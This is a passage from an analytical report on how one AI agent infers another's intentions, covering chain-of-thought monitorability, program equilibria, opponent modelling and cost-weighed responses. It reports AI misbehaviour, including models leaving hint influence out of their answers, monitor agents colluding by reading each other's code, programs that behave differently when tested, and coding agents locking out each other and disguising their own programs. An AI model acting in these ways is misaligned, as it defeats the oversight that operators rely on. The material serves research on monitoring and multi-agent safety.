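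Five of the hints added text to the question. Models given these hints switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also depended on the hint and on how Young judged the reasoning.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keywords first |
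| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain words, such as "professor", and asked three language models about the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but then gives a different justification could pass the word check and fail Claude Sonnet 4's test.

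Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, who found much lower rates in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, whereas Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young's figure may be higher because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. These percentages depend on the test conditions as well as the model.

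They still help show how much weight to give silence. After three reverts, the probability of obstruction was 0.35. Suppose the observer then reads B's reasoning for one revert and finds no mention of obstruction. If an obstructive B would reveal its aim 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.14. If it would do so 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.24. Two more records with no mention of obstruction would lower the probability much less if B consistently hides its aim than if it discloses at random. These disclosure rates come from planted hints, so an agent with a reason to hide its aim might disclose less often. Reasoning that states a hostile aim is stronger evidence, because an agent with conflicting instructions would have little reason to write it.

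A model's final answer reveals less than its reasoning. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data but selects cases slightly differently, reports that in 55.4% of cases the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. An observer that sees only B's message about a revert could miss an explanation that B wrote in its reasoning.

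Observers often can't get a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. The written reasoning may also be becoming less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

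An agent's written reasoning is most informative when the agent needs it to work something out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it. If B had to work out which of the observer's files depended on the configuration file, that work would be more likely to appear in its reasoning than a simple preference for reverting. Another test, which Young attributes to Lanham and colleagues, is to shorten the reasoning or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps probably didn't determine the answer. How often this happens varies a lot between tasks.

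### Activations

Researchers often read a network's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these internal numbers. Young cites research suggesting that probes could detect influences missing from the written reasoning. But training a probe to detect obstruction requires examples in which researchers already know whether the agent was obstructive. If every obstructive example came from an agent with hostile instructions, the probe might detect hostile instructions and miss an agent that became obstructive through training.

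### Known and inferred parameters

An observer with B's parameters can run a private copy of B's network and see how it responds to an edit. If B learns from experience, the parameters also help predict how it will change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an agent that uses its opponent's parameters this way.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run rewards. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent would stay the same. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of size η:

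Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

LOLA then adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, LOLA can change its behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent lost 1 point per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and the other lost 3. Pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 points per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move.

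The researchers then removed access to the parameters. The new version estimated θ₂ by finding the parameters that made the other agent's recorded actions most probable. They compared the two versions in the Coin Game. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents with the exact parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while those with inferred parameters did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

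The pair's combined gain per coin is 1 minus twice the share of coins in the wrong colour. That gives about 0.6 points with known parameters, 0.2 with inferred ones and 0 if half the coins are the wrong colour. Inferring the parameters therefore lost about two thirds of the gain from cooperation. Foerster and colleagues explain that an agent can't infer the exact parameters from behaviour, because many settings produce the same actions. Errors in the estimate make the predicted learning step less accurate.

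Even exact parameters don't show how the other agent learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the other agent is a naive learner with a particular learning rate, so two LOLA agents each misjudge how the other learns. Similarly, the observer could have every weight in B's network and still not know whether B will learn anything from the next revert.

### Programs that read each other's code

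Source code can also include the learning rule. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A shared computer runs the programs, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

Suppose the observer and B each decide once whether to leave the other's files alone (cooperate) or overwrite them (defect). The table gives the hours each saves, with the observer's first.

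| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observer cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Observer defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without inspection both players defect and save nothing. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, they cooperate and save 2 hours each. A player who submitted a different program would face defection and save at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

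The copy-checking program compares text instead of behaviour, so two versions of it defect against each other if they are written differently, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. A simple version fails when two such programs meet, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, without end.

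### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

Barasz and colleagues propose an alternative program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. As long as that system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with one that defects against it.

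The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet, because each has to prove that the other will find a proof, which seems to lead to another endless regress. But let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, so P is true. The formal system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" from the programs' code.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

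1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove "L is provable". Together with L, that gives a proof of P.
3. The system already proves that if P is provable, then P. It can therefore prove "if L is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is L, so L has a proof. The system can verify this too, and P follows.

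So P has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The programs can have different authors and be written in different programming languages. The result still holds if the programs can only search for proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is high enough.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the code, but neither program searched for a proof of defection. The outcome can depend on which proof the programs search for. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect, even though that rule sounds friendlier.

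They also settle the open question of what happens when a program of one kind meets one of the other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since the first never cooperates with a defector, it defects, and the friendlier program cooperates and does worse. The proof assistant Lean checked these results, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by language-model agents.

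Having both programs' complete code doesn't always settle the outcome. Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program with itself, and Duclaux and colleagues could determine the result of 69. In one of the other nine, the proof-searching program meets a program that defects only against one particular opponent, which is a different program. The second program searches for a proof that it has met that opponent, fails to find one, and cooperates. To predict this, the first program needs a proof that the second's search fails, and that proof may exceed the first program's length limit. Whether the proof is too long is tied to an open question about the lengths of proofs. If it is too long, the first program defects even though the second cooperates.

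### Language models as players

These programs are short and were designed for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read ordinary strategy code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They were shown three versions of the code: the original, one without comments or class names, and one with every name replaced by meaningless text.

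| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to reason first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked to reason first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, asked for the answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models didn't depend much on helpful names. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models have overtaken all the models tested, but the test was narrow. A program that cooperates with a constant cooperator might still defect forever after one mistake by its opponent, and this test wouldn't reveal that.

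In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. They played ten times in each run, and between games they could read the opponent's previous code and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

According to GPT-4o, which classified the programs, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints to any significant extent. They didn't score much higher than their opponents. In simulations where higher-scoring types became more common, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

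The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less after that. The agents still responded to one another, since only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The agents mostly adapted between games, so one that changed its approach could be ahead of its opponent for a game. The experiment guaranteed that each program received the code its opponent ran.

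### When programs see only part of each other

In most real situations, an agent has only partial information about another agent's mechanism. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent's program instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program its opponent might submit. With full transparency, the belief puts all its probability on the opponent's actual program. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

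Cooperation depends on whether the belief a player receives about its opponent's program would reveal a change in the opponent's behaviour. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive and any action it might prefer, another program would take that action given that belief and look the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, inspection doesn't change the equilibria. As long as neither player picks its program at random, the possible outcomes are exactly the ordinary game's equilibria in which neither player randomises.

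Suppose two programs cooperate in an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and one player could switch to a program that defects but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent would have the same belief and still cooperate, so the first player would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium. Cooperation fails even if only one player has such lookalikes, because that player will defect in any equilibrium and the other can then avoid a loss only by defecting too. Cooperation is therefore not stable when the observer sees only a description that many versions of B would fit, even if B can read the observer's code.

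Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using eight programs and the payoffs in the table above. Each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution. The researchers define transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so at a transparency of 0.48 the signal removes about 1.44 bits on average.

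They tried two kinds of signal. A program is likely to mix up opponents that act alike when the signal is based on behaviour, and opponents with similar code when it is based on code. The table shows the lowest tested transparency, to the nearest hundredth, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Code-based signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
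| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The change is abrupt because a program with this caution defects when the total is 0.79 and cooperates when it is 0.80. At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, but any signal short of full transparency leaves some probability on opponents it would defect against.

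The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs and assume that the unresolved proofs described earlier are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold at each level of caution. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so whether the populations reached cooperation also depended on how the simulation made successful programs more common.

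The proof-searching program is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation when transparency is partial. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and it assigns a probability of 0.85 to the opponent being a program it can prove would cooperate and 0.15 to the opponent being one that always defects. It cooperates because 0.85 exceeds 0.8. If the opponent in fact always defects, the program loses an hour, even though its proofs about the other programs are correct.

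### Whether the code shown is the code running

Tennenholtz's shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players have read, but the observer in the codebase can't be sure that the code it reads is the code that runs. Suppose it finds a script in the repository that restores the configuration file from a stored copy. The script may be left over from an earlier project, or an obstructive B may have put it there to disguise its obstruction.

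Suppose the observer would find such a script with probability 1 if a script was responsible for the reverts, and 0.05 otherwise. After three reverts and this discovery, the probabilities are 0.20 for obstruction, 0.36 for conflicting instructions and 0.44 for the script. Reading the code has made the script the most likely explanation, but its probability is still below 0.5. The observer can then check the server's log. If the script ran just before all three reverts, and the probability of that happening by coincidence is 0.027, the probability of the script rises to 0.97. Some further doubt remains because this calculation leaves out the possibility that someone altered the log.

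Checking that the running file matches the published one would help further, but the program may also load instructions or parameters when it starts. If the agent is built on a language model, its source code might be a short loop that sends text to the model and carries out the reply. Someone could verify every line of that code and learn almost nothing about when B will revert an edit.

The observer could test B instead, in a separate copy of the codebase. If B misbehaves on 1% of edits, chosen at random, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. If it misbehaves only when it can tell that the edits are real, it passes every time. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example of a setting where deviations can be undetectable, since a player can change what its program does on any input outside the tests. They add that testing deters bad behaviour only if the program can't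 distinguish tests from real use.

A proof can cover every input, but only for a mechanism simple enough to reason about. For a large network, the observer usually relies on a finite set of tests and assumes that other inputs resemble them. An edit unlike any of the tests could undercut that assumption, so the record of B's intention should include the version inspected and the inputs used.

### Transparency and collusion

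Cooperation between two agents can harm a third party. Suppose the release manager asks the observer and B to report each other's mistakes, and gives each credit for a report. If both would rather that neither reported than that both did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet. The release manager wants them to defect, but if the two agents can read each other's code, each can keep quiet on the condition that the other does too.

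Many plans for supervising AI systems rely on one system checking another, and these plans fail if the two collude. This risk motivates Duclaux and colleagues' work. In their experiments, the increase in transparency that made cooperation possible would also make collusion possible, so they think designers should control what agents can learn about each other. The release manager could read both agents' code while preventing each from reading the other's, though two copies of the same model would already know a good deal about each other. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to show the same effect, but they tested it only on small programs.

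## How to act when the inferred intention may be wrong

Inspection usually leaves some doubt about B, and the observer has to act anyway. Suppose it can lock B out of the codebase. If B isn't obstructing the observer, a lockout stops useful work and costs 100 units. If B is obstructing the observer, leaving it alone costs 40 units in lost edits. The right choice costs nothing in either case. With p as the probability of obstruction, the expected losses are:

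- Lock B out: 100 × (1 − p)
- Leave B alone: 40 × p

The two are equal when p is 100/140, or about 0.71, so a lockout is the better choice only when p is higher. Losses of 10 and 4 would give the same threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

| List of explanations | Probability of obstruction after three reverts | Expected loss from a lockout | Expected loss from leaving B alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
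| Full | 0.35 | 65.4 | 13.8 |
| Without conflicting instructions | 0.90 | 10.0 | 36.0 |

Leaving one innocent explanation off the list reverses the decision. The observer with the short list locks B out, expecting to lose 10 units, but the expected loss under the full list's probabilities is 65.

The most likely explanation isn't always the one to act on. With the full list, obstruction becomes the most likely explanation at the fifth revert, but a lockout isn't worthwhile until the seventh, when the probability of obstruction reaches 0.74.

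### What asking and inspecting are worth

The observer can also look for more evidence before acting. Evidence is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected loss, which it can do only if some result would change the decision. With the full list, the observer would leave B alone and expect to lose 13.85 units.

Suppose the observer asks B why it reverts the edits. The probability that B reports conflicting instructions is 0.2 if it is obstructive, 0.9 if it has such instructions, and 0.05 if it is a script (whose author may have written a standard reply). The observer can instead read B's task file, which contains conflicting instructions with probability 0.02, 0.98 and 0.02 in the same three cases.

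To find the chance of each result, the observer multiplies these figures by the posterior probabilities of 0.346, 0.615 and 0.038 and adds the products. The chance that B says it has conflicting instructions is 0.069 + 0.554 + 0.002 = 0.625. Obstruction accounts for 0.069 of that, or 11%.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of obstruction afterwards | Better choice | Contribution to expected loss |
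| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B says it has conflicting instructions | 0.625 | 0.11 | Leave alone | 40 × 0.0692 = 2.77 |
| B doesn't say so | 0.375 | 0.74 | Lock out | 100 × 0.0981 = 9.81 |
| The file contains them | 0.611 | 0.01 | Leave alone | 40 × 0.0069 = 0.28 |
| The file doesn't contain them | 0.389 | 0.87 | Lock out | 100 × 0.0500 = 5.00 |

Asking reduces the expected loss to 12.58, so it saves about 1.3 units. Reading the file reduces it to 5.28 and saves about 8.6.

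The file is worth more partly because it is harder to fake. If an obstructive B could plant a false task file in 20% of cases, as often as it lies, reading the file would save only 6.1 units. The rest of the difference arises because an innocent B with conflicting instructions fails to mention them 10% of the time, which can get it locked out, while its file omits them only 2% of the time.

Deception also defeats asking more easily than it defeats reading the file. If an obstructive B lied more than 29% of the time, B's failure to mention instructions would no longer justify a lockout, so asking would be worthless. Reading the file remains useful until an obstructive B fakes it 64% of the time. Once the observer has read the file, it gains nothing by also asking, because neither reply would change its action.

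An observer with the short list can't repair its mistake this way. If B truthfully says that it has conflicting instructions, the probability of obstruction rises from 0.90 to 0.97, because obstruction is more likely than the other listed explanation to produce that reply. If the observer finds the instructions in the file, the probability stays at 0.90, because both explanations made that finding equally unlikely. The observer's only hint that the list is incomplete is that it had given such a file a probability of 0.02.

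These calculations also leave out the effect that collecting evidence can have on B. Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory actions may change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and that the observer can't know beforehand what harm these actions may do in the long run. For example, a question might prompt an obstructive B to clean up its task file.

### Using a prediction without depending on it

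The observer can often choose how far to act on a prediction, whereas a lockout is all or nothing. In the earlier file-checking game, a surviving edit is worth 5 hours in the configuration file and 4 in the test file. An observer that edits the configuration file 4/9 of the time averages 2.2 hours whatever B does. Suppose the observer's model predicts that B checks the configuration file 80% of the time.

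| How often the observer edits the configuration file | Average hours if the model is right | Average hours in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/9 of the time | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2/9 of the time | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Never | 3.2 | 0 |

The last row is the best response to the model. It gains an hour if the model is right but loses everything if B starts checking the test file. The model may be wrong, for example, because B has set a trap. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes opponents that play one way at first and then exploit anyone who adapts to that play.

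Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The observer imagines an opponent that follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can against the observer. Here p measures trust in the model. The observer looks for a pair of strategies such that:

- σ₁ is a best response to p × model + (1 − p) × σ₂
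- σ₂ is a best response to σ₁

The observer then plays σ₁. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as solving a game that begins with a coin toss only the opponent sees. With probability p, the toss requires the opponent to follow the model. At p = 0 the observer plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equally good worst case does better than σ₁ against the model. σ₁ already gets its worst-case payoff against the free part of the imagined opponent, so an equally safe strategy would do at least as well against that part. If it also did better against the model, it would do better against the mixture, and σ₁ wouldn't have been a best response.

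In the file-checking game, the observer's strategy changes abruptly when p passes about 0.69. Below that value, the free part of B can still bring the overall checking rate to 5/9, so the observer keeps to its equilibrium strategy. Above it, the observer edits only the test file. In larger games, which have many more decisions, the response changes more gradually.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em. The table gives winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, against eight programs. These included the near-equilibrium player itself and A60, a failed experimental program with large weaknesses. A player that always folds loses 750 on this scale.

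| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 56 | 0 |

Against one other program, the best response to A60 did almost as badly as a player that folds every hand. The restricted response gave up nearly three quarters of the best response's winnings against A60, but still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did. The researchers had chosen p to keep the worst-case loss near 100. They found that moving slightly away from a full best response removed most of the risk and reduced winnings only a little.

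Another way to limit the risk is to stake only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm published algorithms of this kind in 2015, and Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, adapt them to games too large to solve exactly. One version keeps a running budget k, which starts at zero:

1. Work out the best response to the current model, and how far below the safe value it could fall in the worst case.
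2. If that shortfall is no more than k, play the best response. Otherwise play the safe strategy.
3. After the round, assume that the opponent played as damagingly as its observed action allows. Add the resulting expected payoff to k and subtract the safe value.

Suppose B wastes an hour checking a documentation file that nobody edits. The observer's safe strategy then earns 4.4 hours on average instead of 2.2, so k rises to 2.2, which is enough for the observer to edit only the test file in the next round. If B checks the test file, k returns to zero and the observer goes back to the safe strategy. If B never makes this kind of mistake and only checks the two files in the wrong proportions, the safe strategy earns 2.2 hours every time and k never grows.

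In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) check the strategy itself. Their program looks for actions that the opponent clearly takes too often or too rarely, and models only the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence. It then computes a restricted response and calculates the most that any opponent could win against that response. The program plays the response only if this loss is within a set budget. A wrong model can therefore make the program miss potential winnings, but can't push its expected loss over the budget.

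In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 flawed opponents, the program won 0.21 chips per hand, out of a possible 1.17. A player that used the same model but chose with equal probability between the best response and the equilibrium strategy won 0.23, but its worst-case loss was 2.04. The researchers also tested an opponent that played badly until the program adapted, then switched to the best possible response to the program. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while a version without the budget lost 1.25.

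This method is limited by how much evidence it has. Among 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Gathering that evidence is also risky, and *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case limit to every probing strategy.

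These guarantees all assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. In the codebase, preparing for the most damaging possible B would be too pessimistic, because most explanations of the reverts don't involve hostility. Damer and Gini propose a method that doesn't require the two sides' interests to be opposed. The agent sets its confidence in the prediction separately from the risk it will tolerate. It looks for strategies that do well against both the predicted opponent and one that responds to the agent's strategy, while guarding against the worst case.

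### Forgiving moves that may be mistakes

In a long relationship, responding to one apparent offence can provoke another. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players, who copy each other's last move, cooperate forever unless one of them makes a mistake or misreads a move.

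| This round | Next round without an error | Next round if one player errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | One defects |
| One defects | The other defects | Both cooperate or both defect |
| Both defect | Both defect | One cooperates |

An error in either outer row moves play to the middle row. An error in the middle row is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, half of all rounds have one defector, a quarter have two, and a quarter have none. The average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both players tossed coins. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't change these proportions.

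Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any amount of noise has this effect and that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, but it also forgives a defection with probability q. Forgiving more often ends feuds sooner, so q should be as high as possible without making defection profitable. There are two temptations to rule out:

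- **Defecting once.** The defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. If it then cooperates again, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q and gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting doesn't pay if 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3.
- **Defecting always.** The defector gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than steady cooperation if 1 + 4q ≤ 3, so q can be at most 1/2.

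The lower limit applies, so the forgiveness rate is one third. After a mistake, two generous players retaliate twice on average before they cooperate again. If each fails to return cooperation 1% of the time, both cooperate in about 94% of rounds.

The rate depends on the payoffs. In the earlier dilemma about overwriting files, both limits are two thirds.

The best forgiveness rate also depends on which players meet each other. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that Nowak and Sigmund arrived at a rate of one third by simulating populations in which successful strategies spread. Grim repeated the simulation with forgiveness rates in steps of about 0.1, and the population became more generous in stages and stopped at 0.3. When players met only their neighbours on a grid, the best rate appeared to be two thirds.

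A player using generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, whether or not a defection was a mistake. An observer with other evidence can be more selective, for instance by ignoring every revert that failed tests explain. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who retaliate only once a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the other player is cooperating. They can still punish an innocent player or miss a guilty one, the same two errors the observer weighed at 100 and 40 units.

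A player can forgive a mistake only if it considers that the other player may have made one. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, now an old model, faced a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating. Its earlier refusal wasn't necessarily a misreading of its partner, because defecting throughout is the best selfish strategy when the number of rounds is known.

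### Reversible actions and open plans

Besides locking B out or leaving it alone, the observer could keep a copy of its own work on a branch that B can't change. Suppose this takes 5 units of effort and cuts the damage obstruction would cause from 40 units to 10.

| Action | Expected loss if obstruction has probability 0.35 | Expected loss if it has probability 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave B alone | 13.8 | 36.0 |
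| Keep a protected copy | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| Lock B out | 65.4 | 10.0 |

The copy is the best choice for any probability between 0.17 and 0.86. The observer with the short list would still prefer a lockout, but only by 4 units. It would choose the copy if it allowed even a 7% chance that its list was missing an explanation, in which case the probability should have been 0.35. The copy also makes inspection less urgent. Reading the task file before deciding saves 3.2 units instead of 8.6, because acting on a wrong guess does less harm.

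Keeping a protected copy leaves B free to act, so the observer can keep gathering evidence about B's intention. Locking B out stops the reverts whatever caused them, and the observer may take that as proof that it was right. If the observer has to restrict B, it can suspend B's access for a day and use that day to read the task file and the server log.

The observer can also increase its commitment in steps. At each scheduled check, Li and Huang's program raises its trust in the model by at most two levels, but if the worst-case loss exceeds the budget, it lowers its trust by as many levels as necessary.

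In the codebase, the observer can start with an action that suits every explanation, then choose its next step when the evidence arrives. It makes its copy today and reads B's task file tomorrow. If the file contains conflicting instructions, the observer raises the conflict with whoever wrote them. If the server log shows a script running before each revert, the observer updates the script's stored copy. If it finds neither, and B has tried to access the protected branch, it locks B out.

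Such a plan needs a deadline, because the losses from keeping options open add up. If the observer loses 5 units every week because of the copy, and the probability is 0.35, then by the third week it would have done better to leave B alone from the start.

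## Cases in which agents acted on a wrong inference

### Three coding agents and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that closely resembles the codebase example, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite a Python backend on a fourth machine in another language. Each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

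Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. All three quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. In fact, their instructions conflicted with one another. Acting on the wrong assumption, the agents locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own.

The agents could have found evidence that the others weren't hostile. An agent that only wanted to stop a migration would have little reason to build a working backend in another language. The agents could also have asked each other what they were trying to do. Many of those that eventually made peace did so through commit messages and text files.

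Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. A settlement was by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It was a truce if all three agreed to stop or settle the matter some other way. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

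These categories describe only how an episode ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force and then reversed the lockout, and Anthropic counted these as truces. Anthropic also reports that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. The 98% figure therefore means that Mythos 5 nearly always stopped, but it may often have done damage first.

Agents that assumed hostility also provoked behaviour that seemed to confirm it. Once an agent had retaliated, the others did face deliberate interference, although they were still wrong about why it had started. In the codebase, suppose B locks the observer's account. For an unprovoked lock, the observer might assign a probability of 0.5 if B is obstructing it and 0.02 if B has conflicting instructions. Prior odds of 1 to 6 then become about 4 to 1 in favour of obstruction. But if the observer had locked B's account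 first, an agent with conflicting instructions might well retaliate, say with probability 0.4 instead of 0.02, and the odds would move only to about 1 to 5. An observer that leaves its own actions out of the record will mistake retaliation for strong evidence that the other agent was hostile from the start.

Using three copies of one model probably made this worse, because copies tend to make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for a new code branch. If one copy assumes hostility by default, the other two probably do as well, and none is likely to be patient enough to break the cycle.

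### Knowing the motive and choosing to stop

In the episodes where agents reached a truce, they had recognised that the others were following conflicting directives. This does not show that better inference produced the truces, because an agent can recognise another's motive without being disposed to de-escalate.

One Opus 4.6 agent worked out that a rival wanted the backend in TypeScript, and used this to plan how to disguise its own version. A Mythos Preview agent described the others as possibly "real colleagues" while weighing whether to revoke their access. Both agents had some understanding of the other side, but it didn't determine what they would do. An agent may also stop fighting because it gives up, without understanding anything about the others.

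In the decision table for locking out B, the observer counted a loss of 100 units if it locked out an innocent B, mostly because B's useful work would stop. An observer that cares only about its own task would leave out that loss, so it could correctly believe that B was innocent and still find a lockout worthwhile.

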